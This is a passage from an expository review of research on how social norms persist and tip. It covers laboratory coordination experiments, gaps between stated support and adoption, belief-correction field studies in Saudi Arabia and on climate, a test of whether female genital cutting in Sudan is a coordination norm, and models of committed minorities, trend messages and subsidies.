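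### Groups that outgrow their norm

Centola and colleagues planted people who forced a change that made nobody better off. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, instead studied a norm that becomes bad for everyone when nobody is committed to replacing it.

In this experiment, 1,020 students in San Diego played in 54 groups, nearly all with 20 members. In each period, each person chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm in every group. Then, at random moments, one person after another began to earn more from green, until green was better for all. Everybody knew that this would happen and how fast. When partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people using the other colour, so the first people to switch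 paid the most.

Let b be what a person gains from choosing the colour they prefer, p the largest possible penalty and q the share of people on green. Suppose that the penalty rises in proportion to the share on the other colour. Someone who chooses green then meets a blue player with probability 1 − q and pays (1 − q)p, an expected loss of (1 − q)²p. Someone who chooses blue expects to lose q²p. Green is the better choice when

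b − (1 − q)²p > −q²p,

which simplifies to q > ½ − ½(b/p). This is the tipping threshold that Andreoni and colleagues use. They varied it by changing b or p, and in five further conditions they kept it at 43% and changed something else. Each condition had six groups.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
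| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the four people who had used the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Green would not have spread in any of these groups if people had followed best response. At a threshold of 30%, b is 0.4p, so the first person to choose green loses about 0.6p in that period, yet all six groups switched. People were willing to lose money for a while because they expected others to follow. Young left this forward-looking behaviour out of the model of adoption.

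Andreoni and colleagues represent this with a number γ for each person, which is how many rounds sooner the person thinks the group will change if they switch now. It lowers the person's own threshold to ½ − ½(1 + γ)(b/p), and they are willing to go first when that threshold reaches zero. The researchers estimated that γ has an average of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. With these estimates, about 55% of people who prefer green would go first when the tipping threshold is 30%, but only about 1% would when it is 43%. At the higher threshold, a group can easily have no one willing to go first.

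The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. It fits the other conditions only with different values of γ, which Andreoni and colleagues worked out from the results. In those conditions, 16 of 30 groups switched at the same 43% threshold at which every baseline group had failed to switch. So even when researchers know the payoffs exactly, they cannot predict whether a group will change without knowing what people expect of each other.

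Their model also correctly predicts what happened in all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups. But the two experiments measure different things. Centola and colleagues' 25% is the share of people who must be committed to the alternative. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment nobody is committed, and change became rare when more than 35% of people had to switch before switching was worthwhile. The two figures therefore can't be combined into a claim that change takes "25% to 35%" of a population.

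When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and raised it over time, especially after paying a large one. Andreoni and colleagues think they wanted to avoid the costs of a transition. This is another reason people might punish departures from a norm they would be better off without, and unlike false enforcement, it does not involve pretending to like the norm.

The people who switched early were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed on blue throughout, even in groups that did change. The prize for early adopters increased their number in every group, but only half the groups switched, perhaps because the prize did not reward the slightly more cautious people who had to follow for a group to change.

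Instant feedback seems to have backfired. It produced one rapid change, but in the other groups people made fewer attempts to switch than in the baseline, probably because they could see at once that nearly everyone was still choosing blue. Three of the six groups of ten changed, compared with none of the six groups of twenty, but that difference could easily be luck. The groups of ten had the lowest average earnings of all the conditions because their transitions took a long time.

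### Telling people what others prefer

The poll took place in period 14, when most people could be expected to prefer green. Participants already knew how fast preferences were changing, so they had no reason to believe that most others still liked blue. They could learn from the poll how many people in their own group had changed, and they knew that everyone else now had this information too. The poll's success suggests that information can end a bad norm by changing what people expect others to do, even if it hardly changes what they think others want.

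Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020), in *‘Everybody’s doing it’*, tested the role of information more directly by asking whether a bad norm survives when people know what others prefer. Their results clearly favoured pluralistic ignorance over coordination with correct beliefs as the explanation for why bad norms persist. They also found that a bad norm persists only when the pressure to match others is strong.

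The baseline groups in San Diego stayed on blue although everybody knew that preferences were moving to green, so a norm can also survive without a widespread mistake about preferences. The two results are compatible if people need fairly exact information before they act. Someone deciding whether to go first is helped more by seeing that 17 of 20 people have changed their minds than by knowing that most of the group probably has. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some participants the poll result privately and announcing it to everyone in other groups. If only the announcement led groups to switch, expectations about behaviour would be the main obstacle.

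### What the experiments do not test

In all of these tipping experiments, money determined what people preferred. Someone in San Diego wanted green because green paid more, and would not have come to like blue by watching others choose it. In the two-layer model of Zino and colleagues, susceptibility (μ) lets people's preferences change in that way. The preferences of Duffy and Lafky's players also changed during the game, but the researchers changed them.

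*Data-Informed Modeling of the Formation, Persistence, and Evolution of Social Norms* (Ye and Zino, 2025) lists experiments that support two opinion models on their own, the French–DeGroot averaging rule and Friedkin and Johnsen's version with prejudice. Few experiments measure opinions and actions together, which is necessary to estimate how strongly each affects the other. Researchers could measure both by having people discuss two real options with one set of partners while watching a different set choose between them, and by asking for private opinions after every round.

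Even that design might not measure μ precisely enough. Raising μ from 0.002 to 0.006 could change the outcome in the simulations, but it shifts a person's opinion by at most 0.008 in a single revision, which is too little for any questionnaire to detect. Researchers would have to follow many people over many revisions, or study groups in which μ is much larger.

The sessions were also short, lasting less than 75 minutes in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment and 20 to 30 minutes in Ye and colleagues'. People can form a habit of typing "Mary" in that time, but not the attachment they have to a custom they grew up with. Participants were anonymous strangers who risked a few dollars at most, not a friendship or a daughter's marriage. Stronger attachments would probably make real norms harder to tip than laboratory ones. But friends can talk to each other and agree to switch together, which none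 of these designs allowed.

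## The gap between stated support and actual uptake

In the laboratory, researchers know what people prefer because they set the payoffs. Outside it, they have to ask people and compare the answers with what those people do. The gap between support and uptake is

gap = S − A,

where S is the share of people who say they support an innovation and A is the share who have adopted it. If 70% of a town favours cycling to work and 10% cycles, the gap is 60 points.

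The gap between support and uptake can be small even when many supporters don't have the innovation, because people who use it without supporting it offset them. Suppose 60% support an innovation and 55% use it. Perhaps only 5% want it and don't have it, but it could also be that 35% want it and don't have it while 30% have it and don't want it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need data on support and use from the same people.

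The survey question also has to match the behaviour. A man who agrees that women should be allowed to work may not want his own wife to take a job, and she may not want one.

### Five causes of the gap

| Cause | Why the supporter has not adopted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to match others | Adopting alone costs more than it brings | Someone prefers Signal, but all their friends use WhatsApp |
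| False beliefs about others | The supporter wrongly expects disapproval | A husband thinks his neighbours object to working wives, and they don't |
| Private cost | The innovation costs this person more than it is worth to them, whatever others do | Someone favours electric cars but cannot afford one |
| Lack of access | Nobody offers the innovation here | Someone would take the bus, but the village has none |
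| Overstated support | The person does not really want it | Someone tells an interviewer they would give to charity, and would not |

The models in this field describe only pressure to match others and false beliefs about them. Modellers can add a term for a private cost, such as the value of a daughter's handwork in the footbinding example, but that term does not depend on anyone else's behaviour.

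Zino and colleagues simulated an unpopular norm among 200 people in which actions did not influence opinions. Everyone ended up favouring the innovation but only the innovator used it, a gap of 99.5 percentage points between support and uptake. A gap that large in real data would be consistent with their model, but it would be equally consistent with nobody being able to afford the innovation.

### What the climate surveys measure

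In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69% said yes. Asked how many out of 100 people in their country would do the same, respondents guessed 43 on average. In every country, the average guess was lower than the share who said yes.

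These answers measure a perception gap, the difference between actual support and what people think it is. They do not measure the gap between support and uptake, because nobody recorded what the respondents went on to give. Stated willingness does have some connection to giving, though. In a separate American sample of about 2,000, people who said they would give 1% of their income every month donated 43% more to a climate charity than the rest. That difference is modest for such a commitment, so some of the 69% are probably overstating their willingness.

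*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found a similar perception gap among 6,119 American adults. The figures for actual support came from polls the same survey company had run that year with the same wording.

| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned to the public | 67% | 37% |
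| Support renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a requirement for 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On each item, between 79% and 88% of the sample guessed too low. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the whole country.

Part of this perception gap could come from how people guess percentages on any topic, not just climate. People tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, and someone with no idea may say 50%. These habits would produce a gap for any popular policy, but they would not push the average guess well below one half, where it was in both surveys.

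Nobody can adopt a carbon tax alone, so for these policies A has no meaning at the individual level. The models also leave out the parties, legislators and lobbyists who influence whether public support becomes law.

Giving money is an individual act, but it is not a coordination game either. Ye and colleagues treat cases like this as public goods games. Suppose that contributing costs 1, and that the total is multiplied by r and shared equally among n people. Each person who contributes gets back r/n of their own money, so contributing changes their payoff by

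r/n − 1.

If 100 people each contribute one unit of money, and the total is tripled (r = 3) and shared equally, everyone gains 2. Yet each contributor is 0.97 worse off than if they had kept their money, however many others contribute. So there is no adoption threshold, and the private cost alone can explain a gap between stated support and uptake.

In the 125-country survey, people were more willing to give when they thought others would. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others would give went with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may also assume that others are like them. Among Sparkman and colleagues' respondents, Democrats supported these policies more than Republicans did, and their estimates of others' support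 were 5 to 12 points higher. Only an experiment that changes people's beliefs about others can separate the two explanations.

### Correcting husbands' beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, ran such an experiment on whether women should work outside the home. In their national survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to, but only 4% had a wife who did. A larger share, 43%, had a wife with a job of some kind, mostly at home. The 78-point gap between support and uptake does not mean that 78% of the men were holding back a wife who wanted to work outside the home.

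The researchers checked for overstated support with a list experiment. They showed some men a list of contentious policies and asked only how many they supported. Other men saw the same list with the statement about women's work added. If the average counts were, say, 1.9 and 2.7, the difference would mean that 80% support the added statement, without any man having revealed his own answer to it. The researchers estimated support at 80% this way, almost the same as with direct questioning, so few men seem to have been pretending.

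The main experiment took place in a Riyadh hotel in October 2017, with 500 married men in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area and on average knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many of the others agreed. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Overall, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low for their own session.

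A random half of the men then saw a chart of the true answers in their session. After that, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that sends women job offers. Three to five months later, interviewers telephoned the men and asked what had happened since. The follow-up compared 190 men who had not seen the chart with 191 who had.

| Outcome | Uninformed men | Informed men |
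|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service, same day | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% (11 wives) | 16.2% (31) |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% (2) | 5.8% (11) |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% (14) | 9.4% (18) |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low or exactly right. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%, while the rate among men who had guessed too high hardly changed. This would be expected if correcting the men's beliefs caused the increase, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

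The men saw the chart privately, on their own phones, whereas the players in Andreoni and colleagues' San Diego experiment all knew that the whole group had seen the poll result. Information about other people's opinions can therefore change what people do without a public announcement. This favours pluralistic ignorance as an explanation over a coordination problem among people whose beliefs are already correct.

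The effect on employment is much less certain. Four more working wives among 191 could easily be due to chance, and even if the two-point rise is real, it closes only a small part of the nearly 80-point gap. Finding a job also takes more than a husband's consent. The other results rest on what husbands said over the telephone and are missing about a quarter of the original men. The researchers also cannot tell how much of those results came from the changed belief and how much from the job service.

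A further experiment measured behaviour directly. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in malls, which paid 20% more. Some of the women, chosen at random, first learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Among the others, 18% chose the mall job and 15% turned up for it. The information raised these shares by 15 and 11 percentage points. The company's own records show who turned up, but the job lasted only one day.

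Bursztyn and colleagues also found that most men rarely discuss the subject with male friends and relatives. The misperception was very large among these men and very small among men who often discuss it. If silence causes the misperception, the misperception can outlast a change in opinion by many years.

Support also depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students at King Saud University in Riyadh, women as well as men, similarly underestimated support for women working, but that the pattern differed markedly for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A wife's job may therefore have less support than the general statement suggests.

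Two of the three economists behind the Riyadh experiment later worked on a survey of gender norms in 60 countries. People underestimated support for women's right to work outside the home nearly everywhere. They also underestimated support for giving women priority in leadership jobs in countries with less gender equality, but overestimated it in countries with more. False beliefs about other people's views therefore do not always favour the status quo.

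### Tests that found little or no effect

Correcting beliefs about what others think of climate change has worked much less well. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People underestimated the share of their compatriots who accept that humans contribute to climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Showing some participants the true figure for their country made hardly any difference to their willingness to change their lifestyle or their support for government action. Their willingness to speak about their views may have risen slightly, by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, but the margin of error includes zero.

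Earlier experiments had found larger effects, but many had used invented majorities, which can be more impressive than real ones. Geiger and colleagues used real polls but still mostly measured stated intentions, and effects on behaviour tend to be smaller.

*Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* includes a behavioural outcome, tree planting, and compares "loose" cultures, which tolerate departures from norms, with "tight" ones, which do not. A message correcting people's beliefs about others made no difference to tree planting in loose cultures and reduced it in tight ones. The evidence that the two kinds of culture differ was borderline (p = 0.07), so the reduction may not hold up. If anything, one would expect people in tight cultures to respond more strongly to news of what others think.

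Several differences could explain why the Saudi intervention had a larger effect. The men in Riyadh learned about neighbours they would meet again, while Geiger and colleagues' participants learned about strangers across a whole nation. Neighbours can see when a wife goes out to work, but few notice which electricity contract a household has. The Saudi men's beliefs about others were also less accurate on average. Finally, correcting such beliefs can help only people who are held back by fear of disapproval, not those held back by money or inconvenience.

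### A test for coordination in Sudan

Possible causes of the gap include people's beliefs about others' opinions and pressure to match others' behaviour. A study of female genital cutting tested for this pressure without asking anyone's opinion of the practice. Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* extended the marriage-market account of footbinding to infibulation, the most severe form of cutting.

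Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, wrote the theory down as a game. A marriage is worth b to a family and succeeds only if both families have the same custom. Cutting costs c, which covers the pain and the danger to the girl. Let p be the share of families that do not cut. A family that does not cut expects pb, and a family that cuts expects (1 − p)b − c. Not cutting is the better choice when

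p > (b − c)/(2b).

If b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 25%. Every family ends up cutting below the threshold, and none does above it. Cutting rates in communities should therefore cluster near 0% and 100%.

In 2013, the researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls entering primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Because parents might not have answered truthfully about cutting, the team gathered evidence during the medical examination at the start of school. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in early childhood, and traces remain on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

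One community had a rate of 100%. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no break between a low group and a high one. Efferson and colleagues then compared three statistical models using a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

| Assumption | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All communities have the same rate | 1 | 434 |
| There are two kinds of community, one with a low rate and one with a high rate | 3 | 320 |
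| Every community has its own rate | 44 | 270 |

The two-group model did not require rates of exactly 0% and 100%, so occasional deviations from the norm cannot explain its poor fit.

A community might have a mixed cutting rate even though everybody coordinates, if it contains two separate marriage pools, one that cuts and one that does not. To test for this, Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's custom. In every community some said yes and others no. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two coexisting norms should have produced two humps in the scores, one on each side of neutral, but the scores formed a single hump close to neutral.

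People in communities with more cutting also had more favourable associations with cut girls (a correlation of about 0.5). So opinion and practice roughly agreed, which we would not expect if cutting were an unpopular norm everywhere.

### Replies to the Sudan study

The study rules out a game in which all families have the same threshold, but not social pressure. Efferson and colleagues do not claim that marriage prospects are irrelevant to every family. Novak's *Why Do Harmful Norms Persist?* shows what happens when thresholds differ between families.

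Suppose 40% of families in a village always cut, 30% never do, and 30% cut only if at least 60% of the village does. If the village starts at 60% or higher, the last group cuts and the rate settles at 70%. If it starts below 60%, the rate settles at 40%. Both rates are stable, and neither is near 0% or 100%, even though social pressure decides what 30% of families do. If the three shares also vary between villages, village rates can spread out much as they did in Gezira.

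Novak estimated these thresholds from data on women in Burkina Faso born between 1949 and 1995, and found that they differ between families. At any given rate of cutting in a community, girls with educated parents were less likely to be cut. Novak concluded that, despite these differences, cutting in Burkina Faso has a tipping point somewhere between 70% and 95%, below which it should go on falling by itself.

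The evidence on how much communities matter is mixed. Novak cites an estimate that individual and household factors account for 87% of the variation in the persistence of cutting in West Africa. But in Burkina Faso, community differences account for about 63% of the variation in cutting, and cutting rates show a fairly sharp break between communities, which is closer to Mackie's prediction.

The motive for cutting also differs from place to place. *Prevalence and Barriers to Ending Female Genital Cutting* reports that 55% of participants in the Afar and Amhara regions of Ethiopia regarded cutting as a condition for marriage. *The role of older women in contesting norms* reports that most people in Senegal and the Gambia emphatically denied this, and that a convention among women themselves upheld the practice. That would still be a coordination game, but women would be coordinating with other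 women instead of with potential in-laws. A test that looks only at marriage could miss such a convention, though the single hump in the Sudanese attitude scores counts against two opposed norms in groups of any kind.

*Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.3% of 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults in nine neighbouring zones wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, ranging from 1.4% to 12.1% by zone. Only 0.5% thought that others would approve of it. Respondents were more likely to want it if the people they chatted with, respected or could borrow money from wanted it too. The study found no clear sign of such clustering among the people respondents would ask for advice on preparing a daughter for marriage.

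Myers and colleagues conclude that a coordination norm does not sustain cutting there, since such a norm would need high support. But support would also be low if a coordination norm had already tipped. In 2010, mothers in the same population reported cutting for 87% of their married daughters aged 35 or over and for 53% of those under 25, so the practice was already declining fast.

The 6.3% may also be too low. Ethiopia banned cutting in 2005, and people may not admit to an interviewer that they want something illegal. In 2016, indirect questioning had put support for cutting in this population at 22%. Opinion may have changed in the next five years, or some people may have overstated their support for ending cutting. If they overstated it, the gap between support for ending cutting and the number of families that have ended it is smaller than it appears.

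### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Most of the Iowa farmers in the classic 1943 study by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had heard of hybrid corn several years before they planted any, although better seed pays off whatever the neighbours plant. Ryan and Gross interviewed farmers in two communities. Almost all of the 259 in their analysis had adopted the seed by 1941, but many began with a small part of their land. Seed salesmen were often the first to tell them about it, but neighbours' experience counted for more when they decided.

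Zino and colleagues interpret this as opinion changing before behaviour. But Ryan and Gross's interviews recorded when farmers first heard of the seed, not when they came to think it was better, so they are better evidence of knowledge than of approval. A farmer who had heard of hybrid corn in 1930 and planted it in 1936 may have been doubtful for most of that time. Switching also cost farmers money, because they could save seed from their old corn but had to buy hybrid seed every spring, in the middle of the Depression.

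The economist Zvi Griliches explained the spread by profit in 1957. Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land under hybrids in each region,

P = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt))),

where t is the year, K the final share, b the speed and a sets the starting date. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes 4.4/b years. In Iowa, b was about 1, so the change took little more than four years. Where hybrids raised a farmer's income more, the curve was steeper and ended higher. The starting dates depended largely on the seed producers, who had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began where they could sell most. Much of the South started about a decade after Iowa, so a southern farmer who wanted hybrid corn in the 1930s mostly lacked access to a suitable variety.

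Profit and influence from neighbours can both affect adoption. The same curve results if each year's new adoption is proportional to the share of farmers who have already adopted multiplied by the share yet to adopt, as one would expect if farmers learn from those who have tried the seed. Griliches's result then explains why farmers learned faster in some places than in others.

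## What moves a population to the better option

Each Iowa farmer could gain from hybrid corn even if others didn't plant it. But in a locked-in population, something has to make adopting worthwhile before enough other people have adopted. In the models, that can be people who adopt regardless of what others do, information about others' choices, money, a joint promise or a law.

### Committed minorities

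*Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2025) adds a committed minority to the 2022 model, in which each person chooses an action and an opinion together. Everyone starts on the status quo and fully prefers it, and neither option has an advantage (α = 0). Some people then commit permanently to the innovation in action, opinion or both. For example, someone committed only in action always brings a reusable cup but can be talked out of liking it, while someone committed only in opinion always argues for reusable cups but may still take a disposable one.

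In this model, each new adopter, and each opinion that becomes more favourable, gives other people more reason to adopt. Since everyone outside the minority starts as far from the innovation as possible, nobody who adopts it later switches back, and the population ends in the same state whatever order people revise their choices and opinions in. A minority that succeeds from this starting point would also succeed from any other.

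This makes it easy to check whether a given minority is large enough:

1. Assume that everyone outside the minority keeps the status quo.
2. Work out where opinions would settle if nobody changed their action.
3. Find everyone who would now gain by adopting, and count them as adopters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody new joins.

If the adopters then include everyone, the minority suffices. If not, they are exactly the people it would win over.

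In the two triangles joined by a link between Cleo and Dan, with a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and α = 0, only Ana and Ben follow if Cleo is committed to the innovation in both action and opinion. While nobody else adopts, Ana's and Ben's opinions settle at −0.5. Ana sees one adopter (Cleo) and one non-adopter (Ben), which cancel out, but the average of their opinions is 0.25, so she adopts. Ben adopts for the same reason. Dan does not adopt, because only one of his three contacts has adopted and the other two, Eva and Finn, strongly oppose the innovation (−0.93 each), so the process stops there. Getting everyone to adopt takes two committed people, one in each triangle.

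Finding the smallest sufficient minority is much harder than checking whether a given minority is sufficient, and no known method does it quickly on every large network. Raineri and colleagues search by trial and error, starting with everyone committed and releasing randomly chosen people if the rest would still suffice. They occasionally add someone back so the search doesn't get stuck.

In a network of 84 people in a village in Malawi, based on records of face-to-face contact, a search found that 20 people (23.8%) committed in both action and opinion were enough to change the village. Choosing the most central people instead took 22. Commitment in action alone needed only slightly more people than commitment in both, while commitment in opinion alone did not change the village.

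The similarity between 23.8% and the critical mass in laboratory experiments is only weak evidence for Raineri and colleagues' model, though they see it as support. The figure depends on the network and the chosen weights. It also describes the best-placed minority, whereas the confederates who overturned a naming convention in Centola and colleagues' experiment met the other players at random.

### When favourable opinion is not enough

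If everyone deals with everyone else, the required minority can be calculated by hand. Let C be the committed share, Y the average opinion and p the share of adopters. With α = 0, a person adopts when

2b(1 − a)Y + (1 − b)(2p − 1) > 0.

The first term is the pull of other people's opinions and the second the pull of their actions. Suppose the minority is committed in opinion, and everyone else still keeps the status quo. The others' opinion is then y = (1 − a)Y − a, and the average is Y = C + (1 − C)y. Solving these two equations gives

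Y = (C − a + aC) / (C + a − aC).

When a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, people care a lot about opinions. At C = 20%, Y is 0.11, and the pull of opinions is 1.28 × 0.11, or 0.14. If the minority has also adopted, the pull of actions is 0.2 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.12, which is too weak to cancel the pull of opinions, so the others adopt. If the minority has changed only its opinion, p is zero and the pull of actions is −0.2, so nobody adopts. The exact threshold is 19.5% when the minority commits in both actions and opinions, and 21.5% when it commits in opinions alone.

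If people commit only to the better action, more than half of the population must commit before the rest switch, whatever the weights. The committed people's opinions still follow those around them, so the average opinion settles at the average action, 2C − 1, where C is the committed share. Both averages are negative until C passes one half, so no weighting of the two favors switching before then. The village needed far fewer committed people because its residents have different contacts. A small minority of the village can be a majority of some people's contacts, and the better option can spread from there.

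| Weights | Committed in both | In opinion alone | In action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, b = 0.8 | 19.5% | 21.5% | Over 50% |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.6 | 36% | 58% | Over 50% |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | 44% | Impossible | Over 50% |

The last row follows from a general limit. For a campaign that changes only opinions to succeed, somebody has to adopt while nobody else has. With p = 0, that requires 2b(1 − a)Y > 1 − b. The average opinion Y cannot exceed 1, so the condition can hold only if 2b(1 − a) > 1 − b, which rearranges to

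b(3 − 2a) > 1.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the left side is 0.9. Nobody would then use the innovation, even if everyone completely favoured it and knew that everyone else did too. The limit does not depend on who is linked to whom, because somebody has to go first on any network. It doesn't depend on α either, because the first person to adopt has nobody to match and so gets no benefit from matching on the innovation.

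### Following the trend

People may also adopt something because it is gaining users, even if few people use it yet. *Facilitating innovation diffusion in social networks using dynamic norms* (Zino, Ye and Cao, 2022) adds this tendency to a coordination game, and *On incentivizing innovation diffusion in a network of coordinating agents* (Zino and Ye, 2023) adds the visibility of adopters. In each round, everyone sees the actions of a few people picked at random from the whole population and usually plays a best response, choosing the option with the higher payoff given those actions. In a share f of revisions, a person instead takes the option that gained users in the last round.

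Suppose each person sees three others and α = 0, so that two adopters are enough to make adopting the better choice. If a share x of the population has adopted, the chance of seeing at least two adopters is

3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³.

Without trend-following, adoption grows only if more than half the population already uses the innovation. These first users are not committed to it and go back to the old option if they see too few others using it.

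While adoption is rising, all trend-followers adopt, so it keeps rising if

f + (1 − f)(3x² − 2x³) > x.

Subtracting x and dividing by 1 − x turns this into

2(1 − f)x² − (1 − f)x + f > 0.

The left side is positive for every x if the quadratic has no real roots, which means (1 − f)² < 8f(1 − f). Dividing by 1 − f gives 1 − f < 8f, so f > 1/9. If people follow the trend in more than one revision in nine, any initial group is enough.

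| Share of revisions that follow the trend | Initial adopters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 11% | 28% |
| Above 11.1% | Any number |

Trend-following lowers the requirement only moderately until f nears one ninth, when the requirement drops suddenly. Zino and Ye describe a much faster fall, to about 10% of the population at f = 4%, but their own formula gives 45%.

An innovation can also spread from a smaller initial group if its adopters are more visible, for example because they display a sticker. If people are m times as likely to notice an adopter as a non-adopter, the chance that an observed person is an adopter rises from x, the share of adopters, to mx/(1 + (m − 1)x). Without trend-following, the initial group needed falls from 50% to 23% if adopters are one and a half times as visible, 12% if they are twice as visible and 5% if they are three times as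 visible. Visibility alone never reduces it to zero, because an innovation with no users has nobody to notice. The two effects reinforce each other. If adopters are twice as visible, trend-following in about 2.6% of revisions is enough for an initial group of any size to succeed.

These results assume that everyone knows exactly whether adoption rose or fell in the last round. That makes the mechanism fragile, because every trend-follower returns to the status quo after a single fall.

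### Field tests of trend messages

Psychologists call information about a changing behaviour a dynamic norm. Sparkman and Walton reported the first field tests in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*. At a café, a message that people were starting to eat less meat doubled orders of meatless meals. During a drought, a similar message reduced laundry loads over three weeks.

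Later tests have mostly found little effect. For *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption*, Çoker, Pechey and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in 22 restaurants inside a British retail chain's stores. Screens displayed a message that more and more customers were choosing the vegetarian options. Plant-based meals made up about 10% of sales with or without the message. Of the nine restaurants the researchers checked, five scored low for following the instructions for displaying it, but sales did not rise noticeably in the other four either.

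*Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a review of such tests, reports that when there is an effect, it is typically one to two percentage points. It also reports that only three of 155 interviewed customers of workplace cafeterias could correctly recall a trend message the cafeterias had displayed for eight weeks. Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026), in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, combined 79 studies of environmental behaviour and found very small effects, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.10. Messages worked somewhat better when they described people in general rather than a specific group, and a change over a short period rather than a long one.

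A message that raises vegetarian orders by two percentage points changes the choices of about two diners in a hundred, far fewer than the eleven the model requires. Trends mattered much more in Ye and colleagues' online experiment, but its players saw the group's choices after every round and had money at stake. Diners are also a poor test of the model, because people can enjoy a vegetarian lunch whatever others order. A fairer test would tell people about a trend in something they have to do together, such as switching to a new messaging program.

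### Paying people to adopt

Zino and Ye represent subsidies and tax relief as an increase in α. But adopters gain α only when they match others, so the first person to adopt gets nothing from it, whereas a tax rebate goes to that person too. This difference affects how large a subsidy has to be.

With a payment s for adopting, whatever others do, a person adopts when (1 + α)p + s > 1 − p, and so

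s > 1 − (2 + α)p.

For α = 0.5, the first adopter needs a payment of more than 1, the full value of matching everyone on the status quo. Once 20% have adopted, a payment of 0.5 is enough, and at 40% the payment can end. If it ends earlier, the people who took it switch back to the status quo. A subsidy for a coordination problem can therefore be temporary, but it has to start high and last until adoption passes the threshold.

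Raising α works in steps. When people see three others, raising it from 0 to 0.9 changes nothing, because each person still needs to see two adopters before switching. Above 1, one adopter is enough, and the innovation spreads from any initial group. Starting from 1% of the population, adoption reaches 3%, 9%, 24%, 56% and 91% over five rounds. A better payoff makes less difference among people who mostly follow opinions. With a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and everyone interacting with everyone, raising α from 0 to 1 reduces the committed minority needed only from 19.5% to 18.7%.

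Payments change behaviour in the field. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors*, which combines ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies, found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations before correction for publication bias, and financial incentives were among the most effective methods. But most environmental behaviours require some personal sacrifice and few depend on matching others, so these results don't show whether a temporary payment can end lock-in. Andreoni and colleagues provide better evidence with a laboratory experiment in which every group changed its norm when the benefit of changing was larger.

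### Broadcasting a message

Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026), in *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions*, replaced committed people with a broadcaster, such as a media outlet or a recommendation system. The broadcaster sends a fully favourable message to selected people, who hear it instead of their friends' opinions. A person who receives it adopts alone if 2b(1 − a) > 1 − b, which is again the condition b(3 − 2a) > 1. Recipients then adopt at once and act like people committed in both action and opinion. If the condition fails, the broadcast has no effect, however many people receive it.

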